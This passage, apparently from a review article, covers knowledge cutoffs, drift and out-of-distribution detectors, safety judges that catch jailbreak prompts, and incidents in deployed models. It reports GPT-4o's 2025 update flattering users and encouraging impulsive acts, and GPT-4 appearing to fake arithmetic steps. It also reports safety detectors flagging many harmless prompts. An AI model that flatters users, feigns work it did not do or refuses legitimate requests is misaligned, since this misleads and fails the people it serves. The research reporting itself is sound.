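These results do not show that the classifier recognises whether a document was in the training data. Park had no access to that data and used dates and fame to infer which documents the model had seen. The two groups also differ in subject and style, so a classifier could succeed by distinguishing scientific papers from articles about famous companies. A fairer test would compare similar documents from just before and just after the cutoff, such as reviews of films released a few months apart. Even then, a new review might be easy to predict because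 it resembles thousands of old ones.

### When the training data are known

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) created all their own data to avoid guesswork about it. They listed about seven million small programs, each of which turns one number into another using up to six operations, such as addition, sine or square root. They trained small transformers on a million of these programs. Given 1,000 input-output pairs, a model had to write a program that reproduced them all.

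The researchers measured the distance between programs in two ways. The first compares the shapes of their graphs, so log(exp(x)) and x are identical. The second compares how the programs are built, so those two are quite different. For each measure, the researchers trained models only on programs from the central 80% of the space, then tested the models on new programs from the same region and on programs from the outer 20%.

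| Measure of distance | Solved at first attempt, inner region | Solved at first attempt, outer region |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The models did as well on new programs with unfamiliar behaviour as on those inside the training region, but their success rate fell by 5.8 percentage points (about 30% in relative terms) on programs with unfamiliar structures. Larger models did better both inside and outside the region, but the gap for structure remained. Whether a model can cope outside its training data therefore depends on how "outside" is measured. Even inside the training region, the models failed on more than 80% of problems at the first attempt, which is strong evidence that the boundary of a model's knowledge need not match the edge of its training data.

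Performance also depended on how densely the training data covered the region. Models trained on an even spread of behaviours solved 30.5% of test problems drawn in the same way, but only about 10% of problems from the other two samples. Models trained on a mixture varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% of each of the three kinds. When the test sample differed from the training sample, the problems that models solved were closer on average to a training example than those they failed. This difference almost disappeared for models trained on the varied mixture.

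The drop for unfamiliar structures may not come entirely from their distance from the training data. Programs with unusual structures could be harder for any model to write, including one trained on them. The models were also tiny by current standards and could not reason before answering. The experiment measured success, so it doesn't show whether the models' confidence fell as the tasks moved further from the training data. The same design would make this unusually easy to test, because the researchers know exactly what each model saw in training.

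### Knowledge cutoffs

Developers of large models rarely publish a complete list of the training data, but they often give the date when the data end. This knowledge cutoff is the simplest data boundary for a model to recognise, but even the stated date can be a poor guide to what the model has learned.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured what they call a model's effective cutoff for a source, the date of the version that the model fits best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and calculated each model's average perplexity on every month's versions. Lower perplexity means the text is easier for the model to predict. If a model's perplexity is lowest on the versions from March 2020, that month is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

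| Model | Wikipedia copy deliberately included | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajamas | March 2023 | 2019 |
| FalconRW | None | About January 2020 |

RedPajamas, an open imitation of LLaMA, best fits Wikipedia as it stood about four years before the copy its developers included in the training data. The main reason is that the data also contain large web crawls, and even a recent crawl can include a lot of old text, such as outdated copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but two versions of a page that differ by a few sentences can both survive, so several old versions may outweigh a single new one. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still best fits Wikipedia pages from around 2020 because of copies on other sites.

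Cheng and colleagues checked this explanation by searching the open training sets for near-copies of the pages and matching each copy to the closest monthly version. The dates with the most copies were broadly the ones the models fitted best. The study is therefore stronger evidence about training data than the probes, whose labels come from answers. Model size made little difference to the date, which also suggests that the date comes from the training data.

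A model can have seen data from after its effective cutoff. RedPajamas also learned from the 2023 copy, so it may give a new fact in one answer and an outdated one in the next. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code matches 2022. The user would get a fluent answer based on outdated rules.

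The end of the training data is easier to detect with news, because each article is new and doesn't replace an older version. Models trained on a public collection that ends in 2020 were worse at predicting *New York Times* articles from early 2020 onwards than earlier ones. Finding the date still required grouping the articles by month, with hundreds for each month, and access to the model's probabilities, neither of which is available to a user with one question about one event.

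A newer test, *LLMLagBench* (2025), tests models on dated events to find when their answers get worse. It compares that point with the cutoff the developer states and the one the model gives when asked. xAI's Grok-4 answered well about events from the beginning of 2021 until late 2024. Around then, its accuracy fell and its refusals rose sharply, so the test puts the model's earliest probable cutoff in late 2024.

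*LLMLagBench* attributes refusals that begin at the right date to training that teaches models to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff. A model could follow such a rule by using the date in the question. To test whether a model is following this rule or recognising the end of its data, one could ask about recent events without giving their dates, and put false recent dates on older events that the model has learned about. If refusals followed the dates in the questions, the model would be applying a learned rule.

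### What models can say about themselves

A model's description of its own knowledge can be less accurate than the signals inside it. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure that it knew a particular player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for names where it had got every fact wrong. Strengthening the "unknown" feature on known names moved the answer towards "no", but strengthening either the "known" or the "unknown" feature had only a modest effect on what the model said about its knowledge, much smaller than the effect on refusal.

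Wang and Lu's comparison of confidence measures supports the same conclusion. On one set of human-written answerable and unanswerable questions, asking the model to express its uncertainty in words identified only 16% of the unanswerable ones, while entropy identified 78%. Entropy did worse on the answerable questions (61% compared with 96%), so part of the difference is that it flagged more questions of both kinds as unanswerable. Its average over the two groups was still higher (70% compared with 56%), although the length of the answers may again have contributed.

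Some models can report on their activations under special conditions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asked what it noticed. In some scenarios, models detected the addition and named the concept correctly. Because the researchers chose the concept, they could check the report against a real internal change, which is impossible in an ordinary conversation about what a model knows. A missing fact may be harder to report than an added concept because it leaves no pattern to detect. The model would have to notice a weak or absent response to the question, or rely on a substitute such as a feature that responds to unknown names.

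## How drift detectors work and how well they do in tests

A model's own account of what it knows can be wrong, so developers also build separate detectors that monitor its inputs and outputs. Some compare thousands of prompts at once, while others examine a single answer. The useful type depends on what might drift and which reference is available for comparison.

### Has the population of inputs changed?

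A company that trained a support assistant on last year's questions may want to know whether this year's customers ask different ones. A two-sample test compares a set of old inputs with a set of new ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It needs only the stored inputs, not access to the model. Comparing a hosted model's old and new outputs in the same way can show that the provider has changed the model.

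Testing a whole set of inputs together can reveal changes that no single input would. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) deals with attempts to copy a commercial model by sending it many queries. Each query looks plausible, but as a group they differ slightly from normal traffic.

For text, these tests usually work on embeddings. A popular one, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

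MMD² = average similarity of old pairs + average similarity of new pairs − 2 × average similarity of old–new pairs

Similarity here is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose it averages 0.6 among the old prompts, 0.6 among the new ones and 0.4 between the two sets. MMD² is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the average between the sets were also 0.6, MMD² would be zero. A permutation test, like the one for the drift score, checks whether 0.4 is more than chance would produce by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculating MMD² each time.

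Another method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It trains on half of each set and is tested on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. With 100 test inputs, it would get 60 or more right by luck only about 3% of the time. With 20, it would get 12 or more right by luck about 25% of the time, so the same 60% accuracy would be very weak evidence of drift.

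Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such methods on CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits. They changed the images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing most examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at a significance level of 5%.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of an existing image classifier, tested one class at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
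| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

MMD has no result for 10,000 images because it compares every pair of images, which takes a lot of computation for large sets. The most successful method used the class probabilities of a classifier built for another purpose, so a developer could use a working model as its own shift detector.

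With 100 images, this method found 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it found only 54% of small changes. Changes that affected few images were also hard to find. With 100 images, the method found 64% of changes when the researchers altered every image and 25% when they altered a tenth of them.

A detected change can also be harmless. The tests found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in one set lean slightly more to the right. They also detected that new photographs showed objects from different angles, which didn't reduce the accuracy of the model classifying them. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues took the images that the old-versus-new classifier rated most likely to be new and checked the working model's accuracy on them. This requires correct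 labels, but for far fewer images than a full check would.

### Shifts in real prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) looked for shifts in WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models. The study compared sets of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 0 for very different sets and rises as they become more alike. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, even though all the prompts were in English.

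To measure whether these shifts matter, the researchers also trained small models on prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged each model's responses against those of a model trained on data that matched the test prompts. The mismatched model lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups.

Seegmiller and Preum describe this as a large drop in performance, but a loss rate doesn't measure how much worse the answers were. A slightly better answer wins a comparison just as a much better one does, and without ties, two equally good models would each lose half the time. Another problem with the comparison over time is that the training answers came from various OpenAI models, so a model trained on later data may have learned from better answers as well as more recent prompts.

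The choice of embedding also affects what a test can find. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that two-sample tests can give different results for the same data when it is represented differently. If an embedding largely ignores numbers, a test that uses it could miss a shift from recipes for four people to recipes for four hundred.

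### Comparing an answer with its source

A two-sample test can also compare a prompt or source document with the model's answer. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) treat the activations for the source's tokens as the old set and those for the answer's tokens as the new set. They count how many source tokens have another source token as their nearest neighbour. With 50 tokens in each set, each source token has 99 possible neighbours, 49 of them from the source. If the sets don't differ, the expected count is 50 × 49/99, or about 25. A count of 45 would mean that the answer's activations lie mostly in a different region from the source's.

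The researchers report that this test is competitive with MMD at detecting answers that depart from their source, and it takes less computation. The formula assumes independent points, but the tokens in a text depend strongly on one another. An answer can also differ from its source for a good reason, such as when it explains a legal document in plain English.

### Is this one input unusual?

Detecting that a set of prompts has changed doesn't show which prompts are unusual. A simple way to find them is to measure how far each prompt's embedding lies from its nearest neighbours in a stored collection of familiar prompts, or from the centre of that collection. This requires an embedding model and some familiar examples, but no access to the model that will answer the prompts.

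Plain distance treats all directions alike, although embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by accounting for the spread of the familiar data in each direction. A distance of three units is ordinary in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but very unusual where it is 0.5. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, used both measures to separate 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones. Plain distance from the centre gave an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944.

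Their main method adapts the idea of a typical set to safety. It treats harmful prompts as departures from normal use, so it learns only from safe examples, about 40,000 of them. It works as follows:

1. Three embedding models each turn the new prompt into a list of numbers.
2. Around each safe prompt, the method draws a ball that reaches its nearest safe neighbours. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball, and inside how many.
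3. It then draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test, and records whether any safe prompts fall inside, and how many.
4. This gives four measurements per embedding model, or twelve in total. A statistical model fitted to the measurements for safe prompts scores how unusual the twelve are.

Because of the third step, a prompt's score depends partly on which other prompts the system tests at the same time.

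The researchers report the false positive rate at 95%, which is the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful ones. These are some results for one version of the method:

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive social-media posts | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench, direct requests for harmful help | 0.958 | 17.3% |
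| JailbreakBench, attempts to get round a model's safeguards | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| XSTest, harmful requests worded much like harmless ones | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The OffensEval result is less impressive than it looks, because the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants and the harmful texts came from social media. A detector could separate them by writing style alone, without detecting whether a post was offensive. Harmless posts from the same source would be a fairer comparison.

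Ganguly and colleagues call the 2.0% a 37-fold improvement over the best existing method, which they put at 75.2%. But their results include a lower figure, 51.7%, for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service. On another dataset, made up of online comments, Perspective flagged 14.1% of safe prompts, fewer than the 17.2% flagged by this version of the new method.

Another option is to compare the likelihoods from two models, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem prefer. For text, this likelihood ratio can set a specialised model against a general one:

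score = log P(specialised) − log P(general)

Suppose a cooking assistant gives a question about sauces a log-likelihood of −40 and a general model gives it −55. The score is the difference, +15, so the question is more typical of cooking than of text in general. A chemistry question that got −70 from the cooking assistant and −60 from the general model would score −10.

The ratio method requires token probabilities from both models, which many commercial services don't provide. Ganguly and colleagues list the method among earlier work but don't test it. They object to the computation needed to run two models and to the assumption that the general model covers every kind of unusual input. If both models handle a strange input equally badly, the ratio may look normal.

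### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 prompts are out-of-distribution, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary prompts. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

This detector is excellent by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 0.99 if its scores for ordinary and unusual prompts form two bell curves of equal width. But if only one prompt in a thousand were unusual, about 2% of its alarms would be right. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it always compares one unusual prompt with one ordinary prompt, however rare unusual prompts are in practice.

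Suppose 1% of prompts are unusual. For half of its alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 1% of ordinary prompts. With the 2.0% false-alarm rate from the OffensEval test, 32% of alarms would be right. With the 87.6% rate from XSTest, 1.1% would be right, which is hardly better than picking prompts at random.

A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first, made independent errors, and examined only the 590 flagged prompts, it would flag about 90 of the unusual prompts and 25 of the ordinary ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Detectors that rely on similar embeddings will probably make many of the same mistakes, though, so the real gain would be smaller. How much false alarms matter also depends on how the system responds to them. Asking a user to clarify a question is a minor inconvenience, but refusing 495 legitimate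 requests to stop 95 unusual ones could make a service unpleasant to use.

### Why small changes of meaning are harder

AUROC also depends on which inputs the researchers compared. Ganguly and colleagues note that nearly every method does extremely well when the familiar texts are maths problems and the unfamiliar ones are about subjects such as cooking or philosophy. This shows that embeddings separate broad subjects, but not that a detector would flag a wrong sign in an equation or 800 g of butter in place of 200 g.

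A detector can score well on average and still fail completely on the difficult cases. Suppose that 90% of the unfamiliar inputs in a test are about another subject, and the detector ranks all of them correctly. The other 10% differ from familiar inputs by a single important detail, and on these it does no better than chance. The overall AUROC is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

Ganguly and colleagues tested detection methods on near-identical texts, using pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had preferred one response to the other. They treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The pairs had cosine similarities above 0.95, and no method did much better than chance. Part of the difficulty came from the labels, because many of the "safe" responses also contained profanity. The result shows that high scores on dissimilar datasets are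 little guarantee of success on similar texts, though it doesn't prove that small changes are undetectable.

The method can still work when harmful prompts are worded much like safe ones. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests rewritten as innocent questions from a student, and wrongly flagged 4.4% of safe prompts. The rewritten requests followed a recognisable pattern, which may have made them easier to detect despite their harmless tone.

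### Is this answer unstable?

Semantic entropy measures the kind of disagreement that DeepSeek-V3 showed when it gave several dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
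2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.
3. The method calculates the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. If token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace P(c), and this worked about as well in their tests. The method then only requires asking the model the same question repeatedly.

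Suppose a model gives ten answers about a birthday. Five say 3 July, three say 15 June and two say 1 January. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is

−(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

If all ten answers gave the same date in different words, the semantic entropy would be zero. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give log 10 = 2.30, the highest possible value, and wrongly suggest that the model was guessing.

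Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school maths. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

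A longer text needs more preparation, because two biographies can mention different facts without disagreeing. The researchers had a model split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and, for each claim, write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method also detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were likely to be true.

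### Consistent errors and harmless disagreement

A model that gives the same wrong date ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, the same as one that gives the right date ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for consistent errors, such as a common misconception learned from the training data.

These errors may now make up a larger share of all errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models get larger, while consistent ones stay about as common or become more common. All four types of detector it tested had serious trouble detecting consistent errors. The average of 0.790 comes from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023, so semantic entropy may catch a smaller share of current models' errors. The paper suggests adding evidence from a second model's activations, because different models often repeat different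 mistakes.

Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is right. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". The method put these in separate groups because the year alone doesn't imply the day. If seven answers out of ten gave the full date and three gave only the year, the entropy would be 0.61. The problem is worse for open-ended requests, such as naming a cat, where ten good answers can all be different.

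*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that high entropy can't distinguish missing knowledge from other causes of disagreement between answers, so a high score doesn't establish that the question lies outside the training data. Generating the extra answers also takes time and computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which read the model's activations instead, as a less demanding alternative.

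### Has this session left its goal?

Over a long session, a model can give stable answers to familiar inputs and still move away from the task. One way to check is to store an early response as an anchor and compare every later response with it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, use the embeddings of the first response, e₀, and the current one, eₜ:

semantic drift = (1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)) / 2

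Dividing by two keeps the result between 0 and 1. Identical directions give 0, a right angle gives 0.5, and opposite directions give 1. In the CONVODRIFT conversations, the average cosine similarity between the first and last replies was 0.852, which gives a drift of 0.074.

Comparing each response with a fixed anchor can reveal slow drift that a comparison with the previous response would miss. If each response has a similarity of 0.99 to the one before, the drift between them is only 0.005. But if the embedding keeps turning in the same direction, by about 8 degrees a step, it will be almost at a right angle to the anchor after 11 steps, and the drift from the anchor will be close to 0.5.

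Sahoo and colleagues combine this distance with three other measurements into a Goal Drift Index. The weights are 0.38 for semantic drift, 0.29 for changes in the distribution of responses, 0.21 for changes of format and 0.12 for changes of vocabulary. An index above 0.44 signals a problem. A response whose embedding is at a right angle to the anchor would add only 0.19 through its meaning, so the other measurements would have to change a lot for the index to reach the threshold. A complete change of format and vocabulary would add 0.33, even if the meaning stayed the same.

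In their experiment, Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks in coding, maths and truthfulness up to 20 times. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 for each kind of task, which the researchers interpret as successful control of drift. However, they had set the weights and threshold using only 18 tasks with three revisions each, and averages below the threshold don't show how often the index would catch real drift or raise a false alarm. The truthfulness tasks give some reason for doubt, because their average index was 0.354 even though the researchers counted 91 fabrications in the answers. The paper's figures also call for some caution, because it says in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled on a stable result and in another that 91.5% did.

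Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss faults already present in the anchor, like the wrong first answer in the snowball example. The distance can also rise for a good reason, such as when a user finishes one task and begins another.

### Using another model as a judge

A judge model can rate whether the latest response still matches a written goal. It needs only the text, and it may recognise both that the user asked for a new tone and that 800 g of butter is too much. But general similarity ratings are only weakly linked to real damage in edited documents, even when they come from a strong model. *HalluScan* (2026) adds that using a judge model is expensive and that the judge may hallucinate too.

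The judge's rating also depends on how much of the conversation it reads. If it reads the whole conversation, misleading text that affected the model could also affect the rating. If it reads only the original goal and the latest response, it may count a change the user requested as drift.

Ganguly and colleagues tested several models that judge whether a text is harmful, a simpler task than judging a whole session. On OffensEval, MD-Judge had an AUROC of 0.72 and flagged 87% of safe prompts when its threshold was set to catch 95% of harmful texts. On OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8%, while the best version of their own embedding-based method flagged 22.2%. Judges can therefore do better than embeddings when a harmless request resembles a harmful one.

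The form of the judge's answer also affected the results. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 had to flag 100% of safe prompts to catch 95% of harmful texts when it gave only a yes-or-no verdict. Using its probability for "safe" instead reduced this to 36%, with almost the same AUROC. A yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to adjust, so if it catches fewer than 95% of harmful texts, the only way to reach 95% is to flag everything. When using a judge to monitor drift, it is therefore better to keep its probabilities or have it give a score.

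### The methods side by side

The test results below come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Reference | Access needed | Test result | Misses | Flags wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Stored set of old inputs | Inputs and embeddings | Found 61% of image shifts with 1,000 images | Small changes, or changes in few inputs | Harmless changes |
| Old-versus-new classifier | Stored set of old inputs | Inputs | Found 51% of image shifts with 1,000 images | Most changes in sets of 100 or fewer | Harmless changes |
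| Neighbours and typicality | Stored familiar prompts | Prompts and embeddings | Flagged 2.0% to 87.6% of safe prompts while catching 95% of harmful texts | Harmful requests worded like safe ones | Harmless texts in a new style |
| Likelihood ratio | A general model | Token probabilities from two models | Not tested in the work above | Inputs that both models handle badly | Familiar text that the general model predicts better |
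| Semantic entropy | The model's other answers | Repeated answers | AUROC 0.790 for wrong answers | Consistent errors | Several correct answers |
| Anchored distance | An early response | Responses and embeddings | Average index of 0.32 to 0.35, below its threshold of 0.44 | Errors already in the anchor | A new task the user asked for |
| Judge model | A written goal or rule | Text; a score is better than a verdict | Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8% of safe prompts on OR-Bench | Errors that the judge also makes | Changes the user requested, if the judge can't see the request |

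## Observations of systems in use

Researchers testing a drift detector choose the changes in advance, but in everyday use nobody has a list of what has changed. A provider can retrain a model, edit its system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) or alter the software and hardware that run it. Users' requests and the world also change. Observing systems in use can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but when answers get worse, several of these changes may be contributing at once.

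Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, both in ChatGPT and for developers. Developers could request the model by a name ending in "latest", which doesn't identify a particular version.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so changes in users or the world couldn't explain a difference. These are some of GPT-4's results:

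| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a range | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Short programs, as written | Passed tests | 52% | 10% |
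| The same programs, extra text removed | Passed tests | 52% | 70% |
| US medical exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Several of the largest changes were in formatting. The June version surrounded its code with marks that chat software uses for display, and these marks stopped the code from running. Without them, more of its programs worked than the March version's. In the search task, the March version correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but its reply was in the wrong format, so the surrounding software couldn't read it.

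Average scores also understated how much the answers changed. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of the answers were different, so the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

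Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would explain several of the declines. In one test, it followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. But the June version did use the brackets, and failed because it kept capitalising the first letter of the answer. The search task is also evidence against this explanation, because the March version ignored the required format there.

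### Changed behaviour and lost capability

The prime test in the first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could get a perfect score on this test by always answering "yes". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. In their view, both versions were guessing, and the only difference was which answer they guessed.

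They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which cheaper later training changes often. A model that no longer does something in response to a particular prompt may still be able to do it.

The figures in the table come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, on which the March version still scored 84%. The two findings are compatible because the composites were different. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or 5, and none of the primes do. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%.

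This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a rule. Chen and colleagues read eight of GPT-4's worked answers from March and found the logic mostly sound. For 19,997, GPT-4 listed every prime that could be a factor and then stated that none divided the number, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as pretending to do the calculation.

The happy-number results are harder to explain by guessing. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For 13, 1² + 3² is 10, and 1² + 0² is 1. When told to reason step by step, the March version counted the happy numbers in a range correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 27.0% without that instruction. The June version did not follow the instruction and replied in about ten characters. Writing out the steps evidently helped in March, but testing whether the June version had lost the ability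 to use them would require a prompt that still got it to write them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can do as much harm as a lost capability. The distinction may make little practical difference to a customer whose program stops working. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

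### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of what caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It doesn't report a test that removes one change at a time, so the contribution of each is uncertain.

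Some expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluation results looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial was poorly suited to finding it because people often approve of an agreeable answer. User approval had also been part of the training reward, so the trial had the same weakness as the training it was supposed to check. Early use and user feedback made the problem clear within two days.

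### Faults in the software that served Claude

A service can get worse even when nobody has retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed requests made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

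The second, a configuration error, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might suddenly contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault affected the step that chooses the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and this method sometimes missed the most probable one. In the earlier lorry driver example, "fine" had a probability of 0.4 and "call" had 0.1. If the software drops "fine", the probability of "call" rises to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, although the network has computed the same probabilities as before. An older workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

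Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month. Even when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change.

Its evaluations missed the faults partly because the results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. A fault of this size is hard to detect in an average score. For example, if a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer and 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about a point.

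Individual users could be affected much more than average, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

### Accounts from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic traced another series of complaints to changes in the product around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code on 4 March to make it respond faster. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.

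A second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted it on every later turn too. The model continued to work on the task but increasingly lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. To them, it would have looked as if the model was drifting from its goal, although the cause was missing input.

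The third change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests found no harm. One evaluation in a broader set, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop.

As in 2025, users noticed the problem before evaluations detected it. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt misled by the company's earlier responses to their complaints. Outsiders have few ways to check such accounts because the evidence is in private logs and code.

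OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published the same month, reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was strongest when users had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, the habit of mentioning them grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without that personality. Developers had also reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which could reinforce the habit. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too.

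The model's style had drifted from that of earlier versions, and each mention of a goblin was harmless. OpenAI could explain the drift because it had the rewards, the training examples and the usage figures, while an outsider could only have counted how often the model mentioned goblins.

### When the users change

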